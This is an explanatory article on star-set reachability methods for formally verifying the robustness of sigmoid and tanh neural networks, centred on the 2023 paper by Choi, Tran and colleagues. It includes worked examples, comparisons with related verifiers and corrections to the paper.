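# Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks by Sung Woo Choi, Hoang-Dung Tran and Colleagues

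## Star sets, and why sigmoid and tanh are harder than ReLU

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. A common requirement is robustness. For an image that the network labels correctly, this means that the label stays the same when every input value moves up or down by at most a small amount, epsilon. There are infinitely many such altered images, so testing samples may find one that gets a different label but can't prove that none exists.

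*Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Choi et al., 2023) describes a way to prove the "no" for networks that use the sigmoid or tanh function. Sung Woo Choi, Michael Ivashchenko and Hoang-Dung Tran worked at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, and Luan V. Nguyen at the University of Dayton. The US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, lists the paper under ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems, but the footer of the accepted manuscript names another ACM journal, on design automation.

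Choi, Tran and colleagues want proofs because engineers now use neural networks in safety-critical systems, yet a change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a network confidently give a wrong answer. An attacker can find such changes without knowing the network's parameters. The researchers add that verification research had given sigmoid and tanh networks much less attention than their wide use would justify.

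### From labels to sets

A feedforward network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming list x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and then applies an activation function to each entry separately. The entries are the layer's neurons. Three activation functions matter here:

- ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which is flat below zero and a straight slope above it;
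- sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1;
- tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ), a similar curve that rises from −1 to 1.

The last layer applies only weights and biases. It produces one score per label, and the highest score wins.

The permitted images form a box with one dimension per input value, which makes 784 dimensions for the 28 × 28 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network can produce from that box. If the correct label has the highest score at every point of the reachable set, the network is robust for that image and epsilon.

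Computing the reachable set exactly is often too expensive, so many verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the larger set, it also does everywhere in the reachable set. A verifier that uses this method is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. But if the larger set contains a point where a wrong label has the highest score, the verifier has to return "unknown", because there may be no permitted image that produces that point. Over-approximation is faster than exact computation, but it gives up completeness, the ability to settle every case given enough time.

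### The star set

A verifier needs some way to write these sets down. A star set consists of a centre c, some basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights a₁, …, aₘ that multiply them. It contains every point of the form

x = c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ, with C a ≤ d,

where the matrix C and the vector d hold the constraints. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, brought this representation to neural networks from earlier work on other systems. Any bounded convex shape with flat sides is a star set, including the box of permitted images.

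Choi and colleagues use a small network as their running example, and its first layer shows why stars are convenient. The input is the square in which both x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. As a star, the square has its centre at (0, 0), the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints −1 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ a₂ ≤ 1. The layer has zero biases, and its weights are

W = [0.2 0.8; −0.1 0.4],

with the semicolon separating the rows. To push the square through these weights, one multiplies each basis vector by W. The new basis vectors are (0.2, −0.1) and (0.8, 0.4), and the centre and constraints stay as they were. The result is a parallelogram with corners at (1, 0.3), (0.6, 0.5), (−1, −0.3) and (−0.6, −0.5). A bias would only have moved the centre.

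This step is exact in any number of dimensions, because W(c + Σ aᵢvᵢ) + b equals (Wc + b) + Σ aᵢ(Wvᵢ) and the constraints on the aᵢ do not change. Recording only the range of each neuron, −1 to 1 for the first and −0.5 to 0.5 for the second, would give a rectangle of area 2, while the parallelogram has area 0.64. The rectangle includes points the neurons cannot reach, such as (1, −0.5), since the first neuron can be 1 only when the second is 0.3.

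Cutting a star with a straight boundary is just as easy, because it only requires adding a row to C and an entry to d. Multiplying by W takes a lot of computation when a set is stored directly as a polyhedron. Tran and colleagues report that their exact star method ran more than 70 times faster than a polyhedron method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

### ReLU, split or enclosed

Suppose the layer in the example used ReLU. Its first neuron ranges from −1 to 1, so some points of the parallelogram lie on the flat part of the function and others on the slope. The exact version of the 2019 method cuts the star in two where the neuron equals zero. ReLU leaves the positive half unchanged and sets the neuron's value to 0 in the negative half. Setting it to 0 is again a multiplication by a matrix, and it collapses that half onto a segment of the vertical axis from −0.5 to 0.2. Both pieces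 are still stars. Each also contains positive and negative values of the second neuron, so each splits again, and the layer ends with four stars. Three of them lie along the edges of the fourth here, but the algorithm carries all four into the next layer.

With N neurons there can be up to 2ᴺ stars, although Tran and colleagues say the number is usually much smaller in practice. In return, the answer is complete, and the method can even recover every input that violates a property. The output stars use the same weights a₁, …, aₘ as the input, so the constraints that pick out the bad outputs also pick out the inputs that cause them.

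The approximate version keeps a single star per layer. For a neuron whose input x ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the method introduces a new variable y for the output and encloses the bent graph of ReLU in a triangle:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

For the first neuron in the example, the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows values up to 0.5. This error comes from using one triangle instead of splitting the set. A neuron whose input has a fixed sign adds no error, since its output is exactly x when l ≥ 0 and exactly 0 when u ≤ 0.

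In *NNV*, the paper that introduced the MATLAB verification tool in which the 2023 method also runs, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) show how much approximation can reduce the number of networks proved safe. On one safety property of 45 collision-avoidance networks, the exact star method settled every case in 470 seconds and found 42 networks safe. The triangle version took 19 seconds and proved 32 of them safe. An enclosure in the style of DeepPoly, an earlier verifier that bounds each ReLU by two lines instead of three, took 7 seconds and proved none safe.

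### Curves have no pieces to split on

The ReLU method can be exact only because ReLU is made of two straight pieces, and sigmoid and tanh have no straight pieces. In the real version of the running example, the layer uses tanh, which turns the sides of the parallelogram into curves. Stars have flat sides, so no finite collection of them can match the result exactly. Cutting the set where a neuron equals zero leaves two curved pieces, and further cuts reduce the error but never remove it. Choi and colleagues mention a 2010 method by Pulina and a co-author that divided the sigmoid into many short intervals, but it did not scale because the number of combinations grew exponentially.

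Choi and colleagues enclose the sigmoid or tanh curve with up to four straight lines per neuron. Only a neuron whose range has shrunk to a single value needs no enclosure. With ReLU, by contrast, a small epsilon may leave many neurons with inputs of fixed sign, and these can be computed exactly. The largest networks in the 2023 experiments have 1,600 hidden neurons, and each one whose range has non-zero width adds a variable, several constraints and some over-approximation. A star that starts with 784 variables for an MNIST image can end with 2,384. The over-approximation from one layer also widens the ranges in the next, so errors build up with depth.

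### Could any algorithm be complete?

A better method might avoid approximation altogether. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm is fast on every instance, but some always finish with the right answer. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) knew of no algorithm that always does so for smooth activation functions, and they linked the question of whether one can exist to an open problem in logic.

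The problem goes back to Alfred Tarski in the 1950s. An algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical operations. Tarski asked whether this is still possible when statements can also use the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that an algorithm for statements with the exponential function exists if and only if there is an algorithm that settles every verification question for networks mixing ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, which is defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

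One direction is short. A sigmoid neuron with input x and output y satisfies (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and tanh and NLReLU have similar equations, so a verification question about such a network is already a statement of Tarski's kind. The other direction has to build the exponential function out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1, Isac and colleagues use the identity

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

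and for larger x they use NLReLU(x − 1) = ln x. With logarithms available they can express multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b, and then a restricted form of the exponential that earlier work by Macintyre and Wilkie had shown to be sufficient.

Readers could easily read too much into the abstract, which describes the result as one about "piecewise-smooth activation functions, including Sigmoid and tanh". The second direction needs NLReLU, a function few networks use, and Isac and colleagues list removing it as future work. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, the proof shows that a positive answer to Tarski's problem would give a complete verifier, but not that a negative answer would rule one out.

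The positive half had a precedent in *Verisig*, where Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019) showed that reachability is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, and for deeper ones if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The conjecture is that if n complex numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of those numbers and their exponentials jointly satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

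Tarski's problem still appears to be open in late 2026. In March, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) gave a new route to decidability in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, but it too assumes Schanuel's conjecture. In September, *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described decidability with the exponential as a conjecture. In November, D'Aquino and Eterović (2026) still treated Schanuel's conjecture as unproved in *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel*.

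None of this prevents useful verification. Isac and colleagues note that finding a network's largest or smallest output to within a fixed error is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. The open problem concerns exact answers, which Choi and colleagues do not seek, since their methods are sound but incomplete.

### Star sets and sigmoids before 2023

The 2020 NNV paper already names sigmoid and tanh among the activation functions that its approximate star algorithm handles. Its feature table lists both under over-approximate analysis only; exact analysis covered ReLU and Satlin, which are both piecewise linear. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which presents the tool's latest version, also counts the two functions as part of the original release. Choi and colleagues therefore somewhat overstate the novelty of their work when they write that star reachability had previously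 been used to verify ReLU networks and list the extension to sigmoid and tanh as their first contribution.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), who were outside the NNV team, also tried star sets on sigmoid and tanh networks. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, they turned these networks into hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete jumps, and compared their results with those of a star-set method.

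It is less clear how the early version enclosed the curves. The 2020 paper's section on star sets gives no formulas for them and refers readers to the 2019 paper, which deals with ReLU. The networks in the 2020 paper's two case studies also use ReLU. So the software could handle the curves by 2020, but there was little published explanation of how. The 2023 paper gives explicit rules for the enclosing lines and adds faster variants that find neuron ranges without solving linear programs.

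## Enclosing the sigmoid and tanh curves between straight lines

A neuron with activation function s, either sigmoid or tanh, maps an input x between l and u to the output y = s(x). Choi and colleagues replace this exact relation with linear inequalities that every point of the curve between l and u satisfies. If l = u, the output is s(l). Otherwise, the choice of lines depends on where the input range lies relative to zero.

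### Ranges on one side of zero

To the right of zero both curves are concave, which means that they flatten out as x grows. A chord, the straight line between two points of the curve, then lies below the curve, and every tangent lies above it. So when l ≥ 0, three inequalities hold:

- y ≥ s(l) + k(x − l), the chord, with slope k = (s(u) − s(l))/(u − l);
- y ≤ s(u) + s′(u)(x − u), the tangent at u;
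- y ≤ s(l) + s′(l)(x − l), the tangent at l.

When u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so the chord is the upper bound and the two tangents are lower bounds. In their proof, Choi and colleagues mistakenly call the curve convex above zero and concave below it, but their inequalities are correct. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same kind of chord and tangent bounds and uses the two terms correctly.

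Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepPoly in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. It uses the chord and only one tangent. For tanh on the range from 0 to 1, the tangent at 1 alone allows an output of 0.342 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. Adding the tangent at 0 makes the upper bound exact at both ends and reduces its largest error to about 0.06, where the two tangents cross.

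### Ranges that cross zero

If l < 0 < u, the curve is convex on one part of the range and concave on the other, so a chord or an end tangent may cut through it. Let m be the smaller of the two end slopes s′(l) and s′(u). Choi and colleagues use four lines:

- line 1, a lower bound: y ≥ s(l) + m(x − l);
- line 2, an upper bound: y ≤ s(u) + m(x − u);
- line 3, a lower bound, joins (u, s(u)) to the point P where line 1 meets the tangent at 0;
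- line 4, an upper bound, joins (l, s(l)) to the point Q where line 2 meets the tangent at 0.

The slope of s is greatest at 0 and decreases on both sides, so it never drops below m on the range. Line 1 starts on the curve at l and has slope m. The curve rises at least as fast, so it stays on or above line 1. The same argument, moving left from u, shows that the curve stays on or below line 2.

For line 3, Choi and colleagues mostly rely on a figure, but the argument is short. The tangent at 0 lies below the curve on the left of zero and above it on the right. At l, line 1 touches the curve and so is above the tangent, while at 0 it is below the curve and so below the tangent. P must therefore lie between l and 0, which leaves three stretches to check:

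- Between l and P, line 3 is below line 1. Both pass through P, and line 3 is steeper because it reaches s(u), while line 1 ends below s(u).
- Between P and 0, line 3 is below the tangent, since both pass through P and the tangent ends above s(u). The tangent is below the curve here.
- Between 0 and u, line 3 starts below s(0) and ends at s(u), so it lies below the chord between those two points of the curve. The curve is concave here, so the chord is below the curve.

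A half turn about the point (0, s(0)) leaves both curves unchanged. It maps line 3 to line 4, so line 4 is sound too.

### What the extra lines are worth

The table gives the largest output each enclosure allows at x = 0, where the true value of tanh is 0. The first two ranges belong to the two neurons in the running example.

| Range of x | Lines 1 and 2 | All four lines |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.015 |
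| −1 to 1 | 0.342 | 0.088 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.999 | 0.666 |

On the range from −1 to 1, the area between lines 1 and 2 is 1.37, and all four lines together reduce it to 0.28. On the range from −5 to 5, the end slopes are only 0.00018, so lines 1 and 2 are almost flat and the region between them is nearly the box between −1 and 1. The other two lines still cut off a good part of that box.

Because m is the smaller of the two end slopes, a loose bound at one end of the input range is enough to flatten both lines. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, but the verifier can only bound it between −1 and 3. Then m falls from 0.42 to 0.01. At x = 1, where tanh is 0.762, the lower bound from line 1 drops from 0.078 to −0.742. Line 3, which was exact at that point, now gives 0.062.

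Over-approximation in one layer widens the ranges in the next, which tends to make the slopes at the ends of those ranges smaller and the lines flatter. Choi and colleagues describe how the upper bounds move closer to 1 and the lower bounds closer to −1 as the analysis moves through the layers of a tanh network.

### What each neuron adds to the star

The variable that each enclosed neuron adds to the star is its output y, and three or four constraints come with it. In the running example the first neuron's input is 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₂, so line 2 becomes

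y₁ ≤ 0.084a₁ + 0.336a₂ + 0.342.

The new variables y₁ and y₂ become the coordinates of the star's points. The old weights a₁ and a₂ appear only in the constraints, which still relate the outputs to the inputs. After one layer, the star has four variables and eight constraints.

For the largest networks, with 1,600 hidden neurons, this comes to between 4,800 and 6,400 new constraints, plus lower and upper limits on each new variable. Keeping only lines 1 and 2 would reduce the constraints to 3,200. A colour image from the CIFAR10 dataset has 3,072 input values, so its star can end up with 4,672 variables.

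This growth is linear, an advantage of stars over methods that substitute bounds from layer to layer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, explain that most verifiers allow only one line above the curve and one below because the number of constraints would otherwise grow exponentially during substitution. A star just stores the extra lines, but any linear program solved over it must then include them all.

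### Better places to touch the curve

The four-line rule fixes its contact points in advance at the two ends of the range and at zero, which are rarely the best places for them.

*Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) derives the convex hull of the sigmoid, which is the tightest convex enclosure of the curve. When the range crosses zero, the hull's upper edge usually runs straight from (l, s(l)) to a contact point on the curve to the right of zero, then follows the curve to u. If the curve is still steep enough at u, the whole edge is a chord. For tanh between −1 and 1, the contact point is at about 0.458, and the upper bound at x = 0 is 0.055, compared with 0.088 for the four lines. Between −5 and 5, the hull's upper bound at x = 0 is 0.479, compared with 0.666 for the four lines. Replacing line 4 with the straight part of the hull's upper edge would tighten the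 enclosure without adding a constraint, but it would require a short numerical search for the contact point, which has no simple formula.

CROWN, a verifier from 2018, already carried out such a search. For ranges that cross zero, its upper line passes through (l, s(l)) and touches the curve on the right, and its lower line passes through (u, s(u)) and touches the curve on the left, as König, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks*. For tanh between −1 and 1, these two lines enclose an area of 0.22, less than the 0.28 enclosed by the four lines of Choi and colleagues. However, they overshoot at the ends of the range, with the upper line reaching 0.871 at x = 1.

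Choi and colleagues write that the star approach is tighter than DeepPoly and CROWN because it uses more lines. This is right for DeepPoly, whose two lines are among the star approach's four, but it doesn't follow for CROWN, because on this range neither enclosure contains the other.

### A tight neuron need not make a tight network

Zhang and colleagues show that area can be a misleading measure of how tight an enclosure is. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two sigmoid neurons, p = s(x₁ + x₂) and q = s(x₁ − x₂), so each neuron's input lies between −2 and 2. The network is robust if 7q − p is always positive. They compute the output range for three pairs of lines, and the same arithmetic gives the figures for the four-line rule and for the network itself.

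| Enclosure of each neuron | Lowest value of 7q − p |
|---|---|
| Two lines with the smallest area | −0.079 |
| Tangents at the two ends (here the same as lines 1 and 2) | 0.177 |
| Lines 1 to 4 | 0.290 |
| Best two lines for this network | 0.307 |
| True value | 0.334 |

The pair with the smallest area is the only one that fails to prove robustness. The true minimum occurs where x₁ − x₂ = −2, at the end of q's range. The end tangent is exact there, but the smallest-area line is too low by 0.055, and the network multiplies that error by 7. For p, the minimum falls in the middle of the range, where the smallest-area line is better. The best pair for the network therefore uses an end tangent for q and a smallest-area line for p. The four-line rule has both an end tangent and a steeper line at every neuron, so it comes close without tuning.

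Zhang and colleagues found the same inconsistency on larger networks. They ran three existing tools on 20 sigmoid networks and compared the largest epsilon, on average, for which each tool could prove robustness. VeriNet, which minimises area, did best on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other 7.

One proposal is to judge lines by the output range of the whole network. For one hidden layer, gradient descent can find the best lines. For deeper networks the problem is no longer convex, so a fixed rule chooses the lines using the slope k of the chord that joins the curve's points at l and u. If k is greater than the curve's slopes at both ends, the upper line is the tangent at u and the lower line is the tangent at l. If k lies between the two end slopes, the chord replaces one of the tangents.

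This rule avoids a weakness of lines 1 and 2, because each tangent has its own slope instead of the smaller of the two. In the earlier example, where the verifier could only establish a range from −1 to 3, the lower line keeps its slope of 0.42 and still gives 0.078 at x = 1. Choi and colleagues cite this work but do not adopt the rule.

The words "provably tightest" in the title apply to a narrow class of deep networks. The proof requires that no weight after the first layer is negative, and that the first-layer weights attached to any one input all have the same sign. Ordinary trained networks don't meet these conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that the epsilon they could prove rose by up to 251% in the cases the proofs cover, and by up to 122% on convolutional networks.

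### Lines that move during the proof

If the best lines depend on the whole network, a verifier can adjust them for each image. König and colleagues used an automatic tuning program to choose two settings that control where CROWN's lines touch the curve, with 150 trials per image. They measured the lower bound on the margin by which the correct label beats any other label. A positive bound proves that the label stays correct. The average bound improved by 25%, but the number of proved images rose only from 252 to 260 across 16 combinations of network and epsilon, with 100 images each. Many bounds were so far below zero that a large improvement still left them negative.

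Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, give every neuron its own movable line. If an upper line has slope α and touches the sigmoid, the contact point is

x = arccosh(1/(2α) − 1),

and the line's height at zero is s(x) − αx. Lower lines touch at the corresponding negative x. One number therefore determines the whole line, and any α within limits computed from l and u gives a sound bound. The method, α-sig, changes all the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. As α varies, the lines trace out the convex hull, and this is the sense in which the relaxation is the tightest possible for a single neuron.

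Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that also tunes its lines by gradient steps, on randomly generated networks with four hidden layers. Both methods ran for 300 steps. In the experiment where all networks had weights of similar size, α-sig gave the tighter bound on all 20 networks with 50 or more neurons per layer, but only by 0.09% to 1.26%. On the 10 smaller networks, its bound was looser on six, once by 33%. α-sig was much faster, taking 0.1 seconds instead of 37 with 5 neurons per layer, and 10 seconds instead of 83 with 1,000.

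In another experiment, with progressively smaller weights, α-sig was up to 32% looser on the small networks. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to the neuron ranges, since they had started α-sig from crude ranges while α-CROWN computed better ones. Even the tightest relaxation, they note, collapses to a box when the range is infinite, so well-chosen lines cannot make up for poor values of l and u.

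SLiR, introduced by Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, makes it simpler to move the lines. It takes any slope and shifts the line up or down until it just clears the curve. For sigmoid and tanh, this only requires checking the two ends of the range and the points where the curve has the chosen slope. Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on 100 MNIST images with an epsilon of 8/255, using networks with six layers of 500 neurons. On the sigmoid network, tuning raised the number of images proved robust from 29 to 33 for SLiR and from 27 to 33 for α-CROWN. On the tanh network, it rose from 16 to 21 for SLiR and from 10 to 20 for α-CROWN. SLiR took about 40% to 55% longer in total. Its main benefit is that it also handles functions for which nobody has worked out good lines by hand.

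These results suggest that choosing better single-neuron lines for sigmoid and tanh would bring little further gain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead tightens the enclosure only where needed to rule out counterexamples that the over-approximation contains but the real network does not produce. Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), in *WraAct*, enclose several neurons together, which captures relations between their outputs that separate enclosures miss. They report that this verified over 40 of 100 benchmark samples, compared with under 10 for single-neuron enclosures.

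## Two ways to find each neuron's range, and the methods built on them

The enclosing lines depend on l and u, so a verifier has to find the range of a neuron's input before drawing them. In their original star method, Choi and colleagues find each range by optimising over the star. Their relaxed stars use a method from DeepPoly that needs less computation.

### Linear programs

In a star, the input to neuron j is a linear function of the star's variables a₁, …, aₘ. Finding its largest value is therefore a linear program (LP), the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints:

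maximise cⱼ + v₁ⱼa₁ + … + vₘⱼaₘ subject to C a ≤ d.

Minimising the same expression gives the lower end of the range, so a layer of n neurons needs 2n LPs. The smallest networks in the 2023 experiments have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, so they need 400 LPs per image, or 40,000 for a test on 100 images. A network with 1,600 hidden neurons needs 3,200 LPs per image.

The LPs also grow with depth, because each one includes all the constraints gathered so far. In the first layer these are only the limits on the input values, so an LP can be solved without a solver by setting each variable to its upper or lower limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. In the second layer of a small MNIST network, an LP has 884 variables and 300 to 400 constraints besides the variables' limits. If the 1,600 neurons of the largest networks are divided evenly over the four hidden layers, an MNIST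 LP in the fourth layer has 1,984 variables and 3,600 to 4,800 such constraints.

Choi and colleagues attribute the rising solution times in deeper layers to saturation, where tanh bounds crowd near 1 and −1, and report that in the worst case the solver finds no feasible bounds. They do not explain why this happens. One likely cause is that the enclosing lines become almost flat, so the LP mixes very small coefficients with coefficients of 1, and rounding errors matter more.

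Rounding can even make the constraints appear to contradict each other, and the solver then treats the star as empty. An empty set contains no wrong outputs, so a verifier that only looked for wrong outputs would report the network as robust even if it wasn't. On the MNIST networks, the commercial solver Gurobi failed to find optimal solutions, so Choi and colleagues switched to MATLAB's solver, linprog, for the original star method.

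### Back-substitution

DeepPoly finds ranges without solving LPs. For each layer, it stores a lower and an upper bound on the output, each a linear function of the previous layer's values. Choi and colleagues call this pair a symbolic interval. For weights and biases, the two bounds are the same because Wx + b is already linear. For an activation, the bounds are lines 1 and 2 if the range crosses zero, and the chord and one tangent otherwise.

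Suppose a neuron's input is z = w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ + b, where the yᵢ are outputs of the previous layer. To bound z from above, one replaces yᵢ with its upper function where wᵢ is positive and with its lower function where wᵢ is negative:

z ≤ Σ max(wᵢ, 0) · upperᵢ(x) + Σ min(wᵢ, 0) · lowerᵢ(x) + b.

The right-hand side is a linear function of values one step further back. Repeating the substitution eventually leaves only the network's inputs. Setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest then gives the upper bound. For a lower bound, the two functions swap roles. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications and additions.

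Choi and colleagues halve the number of steps by merging each layer's weights and activation into one pair of functions. They justify this by saying that diagonal matrices commute, but a diagonal matrix does not in general commute with a weight matrix. Merging is still sound, and it loses no precision because the step through the weights is exact.

The original star method gives tighter ranges than back-substitution only because it keeps four lines per neuron instead of two. If it kept the same two lines, its LP would give the same ranges as back-substitution, as Choi and colleagues point out. Each yᵢ could then take the value of its upper or lower line independently of the others, and the sign of its coefficient would determine which was better, as it does in back-substitution. With four lines, the tighter upper line depends on the neuron's input, which depends on network inputs that all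 the neurons share, so finding the best combination takes an optimiser.

### RStar4, RStar2 and RStar0

A relaxed star, or RStar, consists of a star, the symbolic intervals of all layers so far, and the ranges of the network's inputs. It finds every neuron range by back-substitution. The three versions differ in what they keep in the star:

- RStar4 keeps up to four lines per neuron, like the original star method;
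- RStar2 keeps only the two lines that back-substitution uses;
- RStar0 keeps no lines, and its set is just the box formed by the ranges.

For each hidden layer, the algorithm does the following:

1. It applies the weights and biases to the star, and stores them as the layer's linear function.
2. It back-substitutes to the input to find l and u for every neuron.
3. It encloses each neuron's activation between the chosen lines, and limits the output to values from s(l) to s(u). RStar0 skips the lines and builds a new box.
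4. It uses the same l and u to construct the two-line symbolic interval of the activation, and merges this with the function from step 1.

The output layer needs no new lines. The original star method solves LPs in step 2 and has no use for symbolic intervals.

All three versions compute identical neuron ranges because step 2 never uses lines 3 and 4. In RStar4, these lines help only at the end, when the verifier checks whether a wrong label can outscore the correct one. For a star, this check is itself an LP, as VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* explains in the documentation for NNV. With ten labels, nine are wrong, so RStar4 and RStar2 can check an image with nine LPs, while RStar0 needs none and the original method needs hundreds or thousands.

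RStar0 is also less crude than it sounds, because it finds each layer's ranges by back-substituting all the way to the network's inputs rather than by using the previous layer's box.

### The tanh example with a second layer

The running example has a second set of weights after its two tanh neurons:

W₂ = [0.3 −0.4; −0.1 −0.8],

again with no biases. If y₁ and y₂ are the tanh outputs, the network's outputs are

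o₁ = 0.3y₁ − 0.4y₂ and o₂ = −0.1y₁ − 0.8y₂.

The inputs a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1. Both methods find the same first-layer ranges, −1 to 1 and −0.5 to 0.5, and lines 1 and 2 give

0.084a₁ + 0.336a₂ − 0.342 ≤ y₁ ≤ 0.084a₁ + 0.336a₂ + 0.342,

−0.079a₁ + 0.315a₂ − 0.069 ≤ y₂ ≤ −0.079a₁ + 0.315a₂ + 0.069.

In o₁ the coefficient of y₁ is positive and that of y₂ is negative. The upper bound on o₁ therefore combines the upper function for y₁ with the lower function for y₂:

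o₁ ≤ 0.057a₁ − 0.025a₂ + 0.130.

The right-hand side is largest at a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, where it equals 0.212. By symmetry the lower bound is −0.212, and the same procedure gives ±0.429 for o₂. Choi and colleagues' printed calculation has some sign errors and a reversed inequality, but its final ranges, ±0.21 and ±0.43, are correct.

Substituting back to the inputs helps because y₁ and y₂ both rise with a₂, and o₁ subtracts one from the other, so most of the effect of a₂ cancels. A verifier that used only the separate ranges of y₁ and y₂, ±0.762 and ±0.462, would get ±0.413 for o₁ and ±0.446 for o₂.

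Solving LPs with all four lines narrows the range of o₁ to ±0.147 but leaves o₂ at ±0.429. The upper bound on o₂ comes from a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, which gives the second neuron an input of −0.5, where line 1 is exact. The first neuron's input is −0.6, where line 1 is still slightly tighter than line 3. Maximising the network's outputs directly gives true ranges of about ±0.122 and ±0.423.

If o₁ went straight into a tanh neuron in a following layer, RStar4 would draw its lines for the range ±0.212, and the original method for ±0.147. When o₁ is zero, the upper bound on the neuron's output would be 0.0012 with RStar4 and 0.0004 with the original method. Both methods use the same rule to draw the lines, but RStar4 loses precision because it applies the rule to wider ranges.

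### Why the shape of the output set matters

Robustness depends on which output is larger, and the outputs' separate ranges may not show this reliably. The table gives each output's range within each output set, and the largest value of o₁ − o₂. All the figures are calculated from the weights above.

| Output set | Range of o₁ | Range of o₂ | Largest o₁ − o₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RStar0 | ±0.212 | ±0.429 | 0.6408 |
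| RStar2 | ±0.212 | ±0.429 | 0.4266 |
| RStar4 and original star | ±0.147 | ±0.429 | 0.4261 |
| True reachable set | ±0.122 | ±0.423 | 0.4215 |

RStar0 and RStar2 have the same ranges, but the box contains the point where o₁ is highest and o₂ is lowest, which no input produces. RStar2 excludes that point because its star still relates both outputs to y₁ and y₂. The difference o₁ − o₂ equals 0.4y₁ + 0.4y₂, and the star's constraints limit that sum.

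If the last layer also added a bias of 0.5 to o₂, then o₂ would exceed o₁ by at least 0.078 for every permitted input. RStar2 could prove a margin of 0.073. The box would allow o₁ to exceed o₂ by 0.141, so RStar0 would have to return "unknown".

The two extra lines in RStar4 hardly change the result. The difference is largest when the first neuron's input is close to 1, the upper end of its range, where line 2 is almost exact. In this one-hidden-layer network, RStar4 and the original star also produce the same set, because their first-layer ranges agree.

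Back-substitution can reach 0.4266 without a star if it starts from the difference o₁ − o₂ instead of from each output separately. This matters when comparing DeepPoly with RStar2.

### An older method called relaxed reachability

NNV's "relax" option saves time by solving LPs for only some of the neurons. It is a different method from RStar and comes from Tran, Pal and colleagues (2021), *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*. Segmentation networks label every pixel, so they have a huge number of outputs. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, an NNV tutorial, gives the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, which produces 180,224 output values.

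*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in detail for ReLU networks. The verifier first estimates every neuron's range from the limits on the star's variables, ignoring the constraints that connect them. It then ranks the neurons whose ranges cross zero by the area of their ReLU triangles, and solves LPs for those at the top. The area of the triangle is −lu/2, but the paper's formula is u(u − l)/2, which can give a high rank to a neuron that is almost always positive and whose triangle is tiny.

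A relaxation factor between 0 and 1 sets the share of these neurons that keep their estimated ranges. The verifier solves all the LPs at 0 and none at 1. The printed algorithm mistakenly reverses this, but the text of the paper and VeriVITAL's *Adding New Reachability Methods* both define the factor as described here.

The tanh example shows how much the two kinds of relaxation can differ. Estimating from the variables' limits gives the ranges ±0.413 and ±0.446 from above, while back-substitution gives ±0.212 and ±0.429. Neither solves an LP. The estimated ranges are wider because the estimate ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

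Tran and colleagues ran 2,850 robustness queries on six recurrent networks for speaker recognition. They proved 2,463 with all the LPs and 1,978 with none, but skipping the LPs could be much faster. For a network with two hidden layers of four memory units each, run over 20 time steps, the method with all the LPs proved 21 of 25 cases and took 509 seconds on average. With no LPs, it proved 12 in 0.43 seconds.

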